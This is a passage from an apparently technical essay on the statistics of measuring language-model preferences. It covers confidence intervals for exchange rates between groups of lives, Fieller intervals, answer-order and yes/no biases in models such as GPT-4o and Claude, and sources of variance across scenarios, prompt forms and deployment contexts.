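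The delta method's straight-line approximation is good if the slope is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, but poor if the slope is 0.15 with the same standard error. With $d=0.2$, the second slope gives an estimated rate of $e^{1.33}$, or 3.8. If the true slope is one standard error higher, the rate is 2.2, and if it is one standard error lower, the rate is 55. At 1.5 standard errors lower, the slope is zero and the rate is infinite, yet the delta method gives a finite interval from 0.43 to 33.

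### Fieller's interval

A method named after the statistician E. C. Fieller avoids dividing. It considers each possible log rate $\theta$ in turn. If $\theta$ is the true value, then $d-\theta a$ is exactly zero, so its estimate should be within about two standard errors of zero. The interval contains every $\theta$ that passes this test:

$$(\hat d-\theta\hat a)^2\le 1.96^2\,(s_d^2+\theta^2s_a^2)$$

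The limits solve a quadratic equation, as they do for the Wilson interval. Here, though, the coefficient of $\theta^2$ is $\hat a^2-1.96^2s_a^2$, which is negative if the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The values of $\theta$ that pass the test then don't form a single bounded range.

Suppose we plot the estimate as a point, with the slope on the horizontal axis and the difference on the vertical axis. The log rate is the steepness of the line from the origin through that point. When both standard errors are 0.1, Fieller's interval contains the steepness of every line through the origin that meets a circle around the point with radius $1.96\times0.1=0.196$.

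If the circle lies entirely to the right of the vertical axis, the lines through the origin that meet it have slopes between two finite limits. If the circle crosses the vertical axis without containing the origin, the vertical line also meets it, and the slopes extend to both infinity and minus infinity. The interval then includes every rate except those between two finite limits. If the circle contains the origin, every line through the origin meets it, and the data exclude no rate.

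| Difference $d$ | Slope $a$ | Estimated rate | Fieller interval | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.00 to 1.51 | 1.00 to 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.01 to 10.1 | 0.89 to 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.02 to about $8\times10^{21}$ | 0.68 to 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.8 | below 0.022 or above 1.03 | 0.43 to 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.9 | every positive rate | 0.41 to 9.4 |

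In the top two rows, the slope is clearly different from zero, so a weak preference between groups causes no problem. The methods agree in these rows, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that the model values the two groups within about 20% of each other in the first and within about 50% in the second. In the lower rows, the difference stays at 0.2 while the slope shrinks. A slope of 0.2 is just large enough to give a bounded interval, but the upper limit is many billions of times the number of people who have ever lived, so even a bounded interval can be useless.

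In the fifth row, the delta method makes errors in both directions. Its interval includes 1, although a difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 is just significant, and it excludes rates of 50 or 1,000, which the data allow. Testing whether a rate equals 1 is the same as testing whether $d=0$, which doesn't require a slope. A researcher can do this by asking about equal numbers from both groups.

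The lower part of the interval in that row, rates below 0.022, comes from slopes slightly below zero. A negative slope would mean that the model prefers to save fewer people. If the researcher rules this out, the interval becomes "more than 1.03". It still has no upper limit, because tiny positive slopes can produce arbitrarily large rates. In the last row, assuming a positive slope doesn't help, because the data are compatible with a difference and a slope that are both almost zero.

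The errors in $d$ and $a$ are correlated. The intercept is the utility of one unit, at the edge of the range of quantities, so a fitted line that is too steep usually has an intercept that is too low. If a study uses 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives and estimates all their utilities equally well, the errors in one good's slope and intercept have a correlation of −0.8. Fieller's method can account for this by subtracting $2\theta$ times the covariance of $\hat d$ and $\hat a$ inside the brackets on the right-hand side. This moves the limits, but the interval is still bounded exactly when the slope is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

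### Why no method can avoid this

In 1987, the statisticians Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang studied a large class of problems that includes ratios like this one. They proved that if the true denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, any method that always returns a finite interval has a confidence level of zero. The confidence level here means the worst-case coverage over all the values that the true difference and slope could have.

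Suppose that a method always gives finite intervals for the log rate, and that the true slope is zero while the true difference is 0.2. Because the intervals are finite, 99% of them lie between $-L$ and $L$ for some large number $L$. Now suppose the true slope is positive but tiny. The distribution of the data barely changes, so about 99% of the intervals still lie between $-L$ and $L$. But the true log rate is now 0.2 divided by the slope, which exceeds $L$ if the slope is small enough, so those intervals miss it. The same reasoning works for any share below 100%, so the worst-case coverage is zero.

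The delta method's coverage declines as the true slope approaches zero. With a true difference of 0.2 and standard errors of 0.1, its 95% interval contains the true rate in only about a third of studies if the true slope is 0.01, and in about 11% if it is 0.001. Fieller's interval has 95% coverage in both cases, as long as the estimates are normally distributed with known standard errors, but it is sometimes unbounded. This happens in about two thirds of studies if the true slope is 0.15.

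Reporting only the goods with bounded intervals breaks the 95% coverage guarantee, which applies to all the intervals together, including those that exclude no values. With a true slope of 0.01, about 5% of studies would get a bounded Fieller interval by chance, and few of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The economists Itzhak Krinsky and Leslie Robb proposed a popular alternative in 1986, based on simulation. The researcher draws many pairs of values for $d$ and $a$ from a normal distribution with the estimated means, standard errors and covariance, calculates the rate for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For a difference of 0.2 and a slope of 1.0, this gives the same limits as Fieller's method. For a slope of 0.15, about 7% of the simulated slopes are negative, many others are close to zero, and the interval runs from about 0.0002 to nearly 200,000. An interval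 this wide at least makes it obvious that something is wrong, unlike the delta method's interval of 0.43 to 33. But the simulation method always gives finite limits, so Gleser and Hwang's result applies to it too.

The theorem doesn't apply if the researcher can rule out slopes near zero in advance. An easy way to check is to ask the model to choose between different numbers of people from the same group. If it picks ten lives over one nearly every time, for every group, the slopes are probably large enough for ordinary intervals. If it does so only 60% of the time for some group, the study should report a rate for that group only with an interval that can be unbounded.

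### Ratios in other studies of model preferences

The same problem can arise with ratios other than prices for lives. In their planned study of financial risk, Buchanan and Foster divide the weight a model gives to risk by the weight it gives to expected return. If a model's choices hardly depend on expected return, the denominator is near zero, as it is with a flat slope. They intend to use the delta method when they can read logits, and "Fieller-type intervals near weak-ratio cases" when they can only see choices. This seems sensible, since logits have far less noise, so the weight on expected return is more likely to be many standard errors from zero.

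*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept an inconvenience for payments between €0.10 and €1,000. It defines the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which the model accepts half the time, and estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the yes and no answers. If the log-odds of accepting a payment $x$ are $\beta_0+\beta_1x$, the price is $-\beta_0/\beta_1$, which is also a ratio. A model whose answers barely change with the payment has a $\beta_1$ near zero and no well-defined price.

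With prices, the researcher can also find lower and upper limits directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and a car over $1,000, whichever option came first. If it always prefers more money to less, its price for a car must lie between those amounts. The same approach would work for lives if the researcher raised the number of people in one group until the model clearly changed its choice. If the model never changes its choice within the range tested, the study has found a lower limit for the exchange rate but no upper one, which is what an unbounded interval expresses.

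Two other papers deal with weak denominators explicitly. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) compares how people and language models divide tasks between a human worker and an AI. The exchange rate can become extremely large when the weight on the worker's enjoyment is near zero, so the authors compare people and models on its inverse, which puts the enjoyment weight in the numerator. They estimate the uncertainty by resampling the 40 answers per trial and refitting the model each time. Inverting the ratio works well as long as the other weight is clearly different from zero, but it doesn't help when both weights are weak, as in the last row of the table.

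*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much material payoff a model would give up to protect the environment or reduce inequality. Each exchange rate has the weight on material payoff in its denominator, so the rates are not finite for a model that gives material payoff no weight. The paper summarises the rates by posterior medians because the rates are "unbounded and skewed". A median is a good choice because a few very large values would dominate a mean.

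They also scale the three weights to add up to one, which places each model at a point in a triangle. A model that ignores material payoff then lies on one edge, at a finite position. For exchange rates between lives, the equivalent would be to report the group difference and the slope separately, each with its own interval, so that readers could see which of the two is weak. This would also help with averages. Mazeika and colleagues combine some rates across models or goods by taking a geometric mean, which averages the log rates, so a single good with a nearly flat slope can dominate the result.

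### Whether dropping poor fits removes weak slopes

As a safeguard, Mazeika and colleagues leave a good out of the exchange rates if the logarithmic curve fits its utilities badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05. In a later discussion of the paper, its first author said that the remaining fits were very good and that the method therefore lost very little information.

The mean squared error measures how far the utilities are from the curve, but not how steep the curve is. The table gives made-up utilities for two goods.

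| | 1 life | 10 lives | 100 lives | 1,000 lives | Mean squared error | Slope $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good P | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Good Q | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Good P passes the test easily, because a nearly flat line fits nearly flat data. Its slope is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so a Fieller interval for any rate with this slope in the denominator would be unbounded. The formula would still produce a rate, which would be 100 to 1 if one life of another group had a utility only 0.1 higher than the fitted value for P. Good Q fails the test even though the model clearly prefers to save more people. Its utilities level off at high numbers, which a logarithmic curve can't fit.

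The safeguard will catch some weak slopes by accident, but not reliably, since noisy utilities produce both large errors around the curve and imprecise slopes. With the four quantities in the table, a good at the threshold of 0.05 has a slope with a standard error of about 0.06, so it could pass with a slope of 0.1, which is not distinguishable from zero.

A model that answers at random would be a useful check on exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues used one to show that random answers give poor utility fits. For such a model, every true difference and slope is zero. If the estimates have equal and independent errors, the log rate follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. About 26% of the rates would then appear to be tenfold or more in one direction or the other.

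There is some evidence that the published rates for GPT-4o don't have this problem. The first author reported nearly identical exchange rates across several runs, which would be very unlikely if the slopes were within sampling noise of zero. Repeating the whole experiment is a good test because it includes the noise from both stages of the fit. An interval based only on the second stage would ignore the error in the fitted utilities, so it could be much too narrow.

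One can also merge the two stages and estimate the slopes and intercepts directly from the choices. An independent researcher who reran the published code suggested this after noticing that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although the models usually got such pairs right when asked directly. The first author replied that small reversals are normal in noisy data, and that fitting separate utilities first makes it possible to check whether a logarithmic curve is appropriate. Both points are reasonable, but the merged version is more convenient for calculating an interval because it gives the standard errors and the covariance that Fieller's method needs.

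### Rewording the question and testing newer models

The same rerun raised a more serious problem than sampling noise. In the original wording, each option says that one group of people is saved, but not what happens to the other group. The researcher added this information, so that the choice became, for example, 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, or 500 Muslims saved and 600 Christians dead. The exchange rates for GPT-4o were then much closer to 1.

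| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The order of the groups stayed the same in these examples, but the log rates shrank by roughly 70% to 80%. The rerun used token probabilities instead of sampled answers, so ordinary sampling noise can't explain the change. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave rates of about 6, compared with roughly 10 in the paper, so the size of a rate seems less reproducible than its direction.

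The researcher was not sure that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from 1, which depends on the slope. With standard errors of 0.1, a rate of 1.4 has a Fieller interval of 1.15 to 1.75 if the slope is 1.0, and of 0.70 to 4.6 if the slope is 0.3. Rewording could have brought the rates closer to 1 by reducing the differences between groups or by making the model's choices depend more on the number of deaths. The slopes and intercepts would show which of these happened, but the rates alone don't.

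Token probabilities were not perfectly stable either. When asked repeatedly to choose between saving a person and receiving $30, GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave a 60% probability to the money and sometimes a 90% probability to the person. The probabilities seemed to stay near one of these values for a while, so several readings taken in quick succession could agree and still be misleading. The first author tried the same question and got more than 95% for saving the person. Repeated readings from a commercial service may need to be spread over hours or days.

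In reply to the rewording, the first author said that the original question deliberately asks about two states of the world relative to an assumed baseline. He didn't expect identical utilities because, he said, spelling out the deaths describes different states. He also argued that the terminal illness question already makes it fairly clear that only one group survives. These replies are hard to reconcile. If the original wording was clear, the added text should have changed little, and if it was not, "GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life" is a misleading description of the result.

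He added that the rates were much closer to 1 when the model reasoned before answering, and compared the two sets of results to quick and considered human judgements. This matters because many current models reason by default. It also suggests that the headline rates describe one way of questioning GPT-4o, and that the model may have no general rate. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether exchange rates shift between deployment contexts.

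In October 2025, another independent researcher applied a similar method to newer models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at about an eighth of black lives and an eighteenth of South Asian lives. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. GPT-5 Mini valued a woman's life at more than four times a man's. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast was roughly even-handed across race and sex.

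The rates are consistently near 1, which suggests that the slopes for those groups were well away from zero and the differences between the groups were small. This is the harmless kind of weak preference. If the slopes had been close to zero, small random differences between the groups would have produced widely scattered rates. An interval for each rate would confirm this interpretation.

The largest rates need the most caution, because an error in the slope changes the log rate by a fixed proportion and so affects large rates much more than small ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to value the life of an undocumented immigrant about 7,000 times as highly as that of an agent of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. If the true slope is 10% lower than the estimate, a rate of 1.22 becomes 1.25, a rate of 10 becomes 12.9, and a rate of 7,000 becomes about 18,700. If it is 10% higher,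 the 7,000 becomes about 3,100. The direction of the preference may well be right, since the same model preferred saving one "illegal alien" to saving 100 ICE agents. But it ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two terms refer largely to the same people, so even a precise interval for either term would only describe how the model values people under that label.

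## Even splits that come from answer order

A model that answers "A" to every question scores exactly 50% in an *order-balanced* test, which asks each question equally often in both orders and averages the results. The model might have no preference between the options, or its tendency to answer "A" might hide one.

### Indifference or habit

Mazeika and colleagues take such answers as a sign of indifference, partly because averaging over both orders improved their utility fits. Order effects were rarer in larger models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed them for pairs without a clear favourite. In a random sample of five such pairs, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A", while Claude leaned strongly toward "B". GPT-4o reliably preferred $10,000 to a car and the car to $1,000, but it answered "A" in both orders when the amount was $3,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that a model without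 a preference uses one letter as a placeholder.

Others see order effects as a habit that can hide a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) discusses this problem in a reanalysis of an experiment where language models chose between human-written and model-written texts. The share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84% across 27 runs, with a median of 40%.

The evidence from Mazeika and colleagues fits both readings. A fixed pull toward "A" would outweigh a weak preference but not a strong one, which is the pattern GPT-4o showed with the car. Under either reading, averaging over both orders cancels most of the pull, so the utilities would fit better.

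*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that order effects are largest near ties for choices that trade average return against risk, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the same for models that judge the quality of answers. This doesn't help either, because a fixed pull also has its largest effect near a tie. If the order raises or lowers the log-odds by 1, an indifferent model picks an option 73% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, a gap of 46 percentage points. For an option the model would otherwise pick 98% of the time, the gap is only about 4.5 points.

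Some findings favour the habit reading. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and warns that they could pass this bias on to the language model. The habit would then have an origin unrelated to indifference. In the text-choice experiment, GPT-3.5 made the same comparison in two runs on the same day and picked the first text 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other. If the model had learned to choose by position to express "no preference", its choices should be more stable than that, although this result comes from one old model.

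A third possibility is that the model would rather not answer. In *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models*, Karanikolopoulos (2026) checks whether models decline to answer in free text the same questions on which their answers depend on position. The questions come from tests of social stereotypes, where refusal is a plausible response to a forced choice and doesn't imply that the two options are equally good.

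### Tests that would separate the two readings

The simplest test is to make one option slightly better. A researcher could compare the car with $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less, at most one of these amounts can be worth exactly as much to it as the car. So if it always answers "A" in both orders for all three amounts, that pattern must cover some weak preferences as well as indifference. One could still call this indifference in a looser sense, meaning that the differences are too small to affect the choice. But this indifference would cover a range of amounts, and a 50% label for every pair in the range would be too precise.

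The independent researcher who reran the exchange-rate code found the indifference argument persuasive, but proposed treating "this option is in the favoured slot" as part of the outcome and calculating what the slot is worth. A slot worth thousands of dollars could hide a much larger preference than one worth a few dollars.

Token probabilities would also help, because sampled answers carry no information when they are all "A". If the log-odds of choosing the money, averaged over both orders, rose steadily as the amount increased from $1,000 to $10,000, that would suggest a preference hidden by the pull toward "A". If they stayed flat and then jumped near the ends of the range, a special rule for near ties would be more likely.

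A researcher could also allow "equal" as an answer and check whether the model picks it for the pairs where its choice follows the order. The position of "equal" has to vary too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on social-bias questions that let it abstain. Reordering the answers made the model switch between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of the items, even though the overall abstention rate under a single order was only 0.21 percentage points off.

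### The interval for an order-balanced average

Suppose a researcher asks a question 50 times in each order, and the model picks option X at a rate of 95% when X comes first and 5% when it comes second. If we treat the answers as 100 draws from one choice probability of 50%, the standard error is 0.050. But no prompt in this experiment has a choice probability of 50%. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the choice probabilities in the two orders and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of draws, the order-balanced average and its *stratified* standard error are

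$$\bar p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2},\qquad \text{SE}(\bar p)=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

This gives 0.022, less than half the pooled figure. When both orders have the same number of draws, $n$ in total, the two are related by

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}=\text{SE}(\bar p)^2+\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4n}$$

The last term is the difference between the orders, which the pooled formula counts as random noise. It isn't random here, because the researcher fixed the number of prompts in each order.

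| X first | X second | Average | Pooled SE | Stratified SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.026 |

In the third row, the 95% interval shrinks from 40–60% to about 46–54%.

The researcher should use the same number of draws in both orders, or at least average the two rates instead of adding up the answers. With 60 draws for X first and 40 for X second, the model in the third row would pick X about 59 times in 100, which looks like a preference. Unequal counts can also arise by chance if the software picks the order at random for each question. In that case the pooled formula is correct for the raw share, but averaging the two rates gives a more precise estimate.

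If the model answers "A" all 100 times, the stratified standard error is zero and the interval has no width, just as with the Wald interval. The statistician Robert Newcombe proposed a method in 1998 for the difference between two proportions that also works here. It takes the Wilson interval for each order and combines the distances from the estimates to the limits:

$$\text{lower limit}=\bar p-\frac12\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}$$

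$l_1$ and $l_2$ are the two lower Wilson limits, and the upper limit is calculated in the same way from the two upper Wilson limits. For 50 out of 50 in one order and 0 out of 50 in the other, the interval is 46.4% to 53.6%. For the same complete split with ten draws per order, the number Mazeika and colleagues used for most experiments, the interval is 36% to 64%, compared with 30% to 70% from the pooled Wilson interval.

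These narrower intervals do not make weak preferences easier to detect. A preference that would produce 52% without any order effect raises the rates of 95% and 5% by only about 0.4 percentage points each. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 26,000 answers, compared with 4,900 if order has no effect. An interval of 46–54% around an order-driven split therefore rules out a sizeable average tilt, but the model could still have a sizeable preference.

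### What a strong position effect hides

This loss of sensitivity is called *saturation*. A choice probability near 0 or 1 is close to its limit, so a preference that would clearly shift a probability near 0.5 barely changes it. Suppose a model picks X 95% of the time when X comes first and 10% when it comes second. The preference we can infer from these rates depends on how the order affects the answers.

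| Assumption about the order effect | Choice probability for X |
|---|---|
| None, simply average the two orders | 52.5% |
| Order adds or subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds | 59% |
| Order alone decides 85% of answers, and preference decides the rest | 67% |

In the second row, the log-odds are 2.94 and −2.20. Their average is 0.37, which converts to 59%. In the third row, 15 of every hundred answers don't depend on the order, and the model picks X in 10 of those 15.

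The plain average is the right figure for predicting how often a model will pick X in a product that shows the options in random order. It is also the safest figure to report, because it doesn't depend on a theory of the order effect. When the order effect is strong, the average will often understate a preference, so it is poor evidence that the model has none.

Averaging log-odds is defensible if the two answer orders shift them by the same amount in opposite directions, because the shifts then cancel. It works best with token probabilities, which is how Jaipersaud and Creager use it. With sampled answers, the average is infinite if X is never picked in one of the orders. The log-odds average gives a larger estimate than the plain average, but this isn't stronger evidence of a preference. With 50 draws per order, the interval is about 47% to 58% for the plain average and 40% to 76% for the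 log-odds average, and both include an even split.

The 67% estimate assumes that order decides the same share of answers for every pair of options. GPT-4o's choices contradict this, since it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders. The calculation also divides by the share of answers that don't depend on order. If that share is close to zero, the estimate is unstable, like an exchange rate calculated from a nearly flat slope.

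### Positions, letters and words

An "always A" result can mean that a model favours the first slot or the letter A. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated these two preferences in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, using three kinds of swap on the MoralChoice scenarios. In the table, the original question lists "A. refuse" before "B. assist".

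| What changes places | New question | Model that always takes the first slot | Model that always answers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | A. assist, B. refuse | changes its choice | changes its choice |
| The letters | B. refuse, A. assist | keeps its choice | changes its choice |
| The whole lines | B. assist, A. refuse | changes its choice | keeps its choice |

Llama-2-13b tended to answer "B" in the ambiguous scenarios, so its consistency differed by almost 80 percentage points between swapping letters and swapping lines. The twelve models averaged 60.7% consistency in ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% in clear ones. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because most order-balanced tests swap only the texts. That removes position bias and letter bias from the average together, without showing which was present.

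Newer models can favour either the letter or the slot. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images. It favoured the slot, since it still picked the first image 51.8% of the time after the researchers replaced the letters with meaningless codes, compared with 27.8% expected from picking evenly.

With yes/no questions, a model may also favor one of the answer words. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when an equivalent wording made "yes" the better answer. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" looks evenly split when a researcher averages the two answers, just like a model that always answers "A".

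### A design that varies question, order and label

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) investigated which part of a yes/no answer produces this bias. The study used 20 moral dilemmas, including assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others. Each sets an action with better overall consequences against one that follows a moral rule. Huang ran ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed, and made 1.35 million calls at temperature 1. The models often refused to answer two of the dilemmas, so the main results use the other 18.

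Huang first measured each model's view without forcing it to choose. The model rated the acceptability of each of the two actions on numerical scales, in 24 versions of the question. The *stance*, written $\theta$, is the average rating of the action with better consequences minus the average rating of the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The binary questions come in pairs that differ in one feature. Let $p_+$ be the probability of choosing the action with better consequences when the feature favours it, and $p_-$ the probability when the feature favours the alternative. Then

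$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

If the feature is answer order, $z$ is the order-balanced average on a scale from −1 to 1, and $b$ is the order effect. Rates of 95% and 5% give $z=0$ and $b=0.9$.

To separate the word "yes" from its position, Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed an action and printed either "yes" or "no" first. When "yes" comes first, a pull toward the first answer and a pull toward "yes" work in the same direction. When "no" comes first, they work against each other. If $d_{yf}$ and $d_{nf}$ are the values of $b$ with "yes" first and "no" first, the two effects are

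$$b_{\text{position}}=\tfrac12(d_{yf}-d_{nf}),\qquad b_{\text{word}}=\tfrac12(d_{yf}+d_{nf})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, with a $d_{yf}$ of −0.91. Averaged over "approve" and "oppose", it answered "no" about 95% of the time. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so most of the bias was toward the word "no" and the rest was toward whichever answer came last. The −0.91 is less certain than most figures in the study because fewer than half of the planned sets of answers were complete.

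In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always gives the affirmative verdict, so a preference for the word can't be distinguished from a preference for the verdict. Huang separated the two by replacing the words with labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The eight combinations of question (approve or oppose), label assignment and printed order give separate estimates for stance, label, position and *verdict attachment*, a tendency to give the affirmative verdict whatever its label or position.

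Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had a label effect of −0.32 with letters, meaning it chose "B" about 66% of the time. With "1" and "2" as labels, the effect was 0.01. If answering "B" were its general way of expressing indifference, we might expect it to favor "2" similarly. But it could still have a convention that applies only to letters.

### Near-zero contrasts that hide a pull toward "yes"

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost free of bias in the yes/no version. Its $d_{yf}$ was −0.08 and its word effect was −0.03, and both intervals included zero. But with neutral labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (interval 0.27 to 0.58), so it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, although equal numbers of questions were about approving and opposing. The effect was between +0.16 and +0.42 in all 15 combinations of five label sets and three reasoning settings. In the yes/no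 version, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this effect.

Claude Sonnet 5 also had small yes/no contrasts (+0.07 and +0.12 in its two configurations), with verdict attachments of +0.26 and +0.32. A researcher who balanced only the order of "yes" and "no" would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

The size of Luna's effect depends heavily on how the question is reversed. The main experiment changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the opposite action. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero, while its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 may therefore reflect how the model handles the word "oppose" more than a general tendency to say yes. The effect still matters for studies that use such questions,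 but it can't arise in a forced choice between two described actions, such as the promise and the theft, because that format has no affirmative verdict.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's contrast 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting shrank the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not measurably change the word effect. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high effort, while its yes/no contrast hardly changed. A low reasoning setting often did nothing, since Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of such calls.

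### Susceptibility and decisiveness

The same order effect can look large or small depending on how close the dilemmas are to a tie. To separate the two, Huang fitted the model

$$P_\pm=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The *susceptibility* $m$ is the distance by which a feature such as order shifts the stance. The *decisiveness* $s$ controls how sharply the choice changes as the stance crosses zero, and a smaller $s$ means a more decisive model. The log-odds are $(\theta+m)/s$ in one order and $(\theta-m)/s$ in the other, so their average is $\theta/s$. This is the case in which averaging log-odds recovers the preference exactly.

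The table uses made-up values with $s=0.2$.

| Stance $\theta$ | Susceptibility $m$ | X first | X second | Average | Without order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

In the first three rows, the preference stays the same while a growing order effect pushes the average toward 50%. The last row has the same susceptibility to order as the first, but the strong preference almost hides it. A model can therefore seem unaffected by answer order only because the questions were easy.

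Three configurations had small effects, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a word effect could easily have appeared, yet its estimated susceptibility was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, and the fit suggests that it has sizeable word and position effects that its firm views mostly hide. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with an $s$ of 0.03, that the data provide little information about its susceptibility. Huang warns that even the GPT-5.4-mini result does not show there is no effect, because the study never defined how small an effect would have to be to count as none.

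Decisiveness is not the same as temperature, since $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every call used temperature 1. Huang could read the token probabilities of two open-weight models. Their sampled answers matched a temperature of about 1, while $s$ was between 0.27 and 0.30 and roughly halved when the models reasoned.

Huang also used the fitted values for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict its behaviour on ten new dilemmas before decoding its binary answers. The predicted word and position effects were −0.44 and −0.37, and the observed ones were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for the position effect, reusing the old average would have been more accurate. The fitted model seems adequate for averages over many questions, but using it to correct a single near-even pair would be much riskier.

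### Decisions in free text

The last part of the study removed the answer code. The model had to decide what to do in its own words, with no letters, scales or printed options, and a separate judge model recorded which action it had chosen. Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 22,471 of 23,035 responses (about 97.5%), and they never recorded opposite choices for the same response. Judge error would therefore barely change an even split unless both judges made the same mistakes. In a typical configuration, the recorded decisions correlated at 0.87 with both the stance from the ratings and the stance from the balanced binary answers.

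These results suggest that models have views that persist when the format changes, which supports balancing the questions and averaging. They are weaker evidence about near ties, where the two readings of "always A" differ. The prompts required the model to decide, so even an indifferent model would have named an action. A high correlation across 18 dilemmas depends mostly on the clear cases. Huang acknowledges that forced binary answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency or from an unusual reading of the question.

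One comparison counts against treating every such effect as a sign of indifference. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was near a tie on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4-mini on 17, but their word effects were −0.70 and −0.03, respectively. Being close to a tie is evidently not enough to produce the effect, though each model might express indifference in its own way.

Enough free-text responses to the same question could show whether a model has a hidden preference between a particular pair of actions. A model with a hidden preference should name the same action in most responses, while an indifferent model should name each about equally often. Most configurations in the study produced 60 free-text responses per dilemma. Even if these were independent draws, an even split would have an interval from 38% to 62%, so 60 responses could reveal a strong hidden preference but not a weak one.

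## Variation that further sampling does not remove

Asking a model the same question more often reduces only sampling noise. Researchers usually want to measure something broader than one prompt can show, such as how readily a model breaks moral rules. They average its choice probability over many scenarios, and this average also depends on which scenarios they choose, how they phrase the question and what task surrounds it.

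### Four parts of the variance

Suppose a researcher puts $n_s$ scenarios to a model in $n_f$ question forms and $n_c$ deployment contexts, and collects $m$ answers to every combination. A *deployment context* is the larger task that contains the choice, such as writing a news article. The variance of the average choice probability is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{n_f}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{n_s n_f n_c m}$$

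The first three terms contain the variance of the choice probability between scenarios ($\sigma_s^2$), between question forms ($\sigma_f^2$) and between contexts ($\sigma_c^2$). The last term is the sampling noise, where $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all prompts. Only this term contains $m$, so sampling more answers to the same prompts does not change the other three.

The formula assumes that each source adds its own shift. If a rewording favours an option in some scenarios and hurts it in others, the variance has another term, $\sigma_{sf}^2/(n_sn_f)$, which shrinks with more scenarios or more forms but not with more answers.

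### Forty scenarios with sixty answers each

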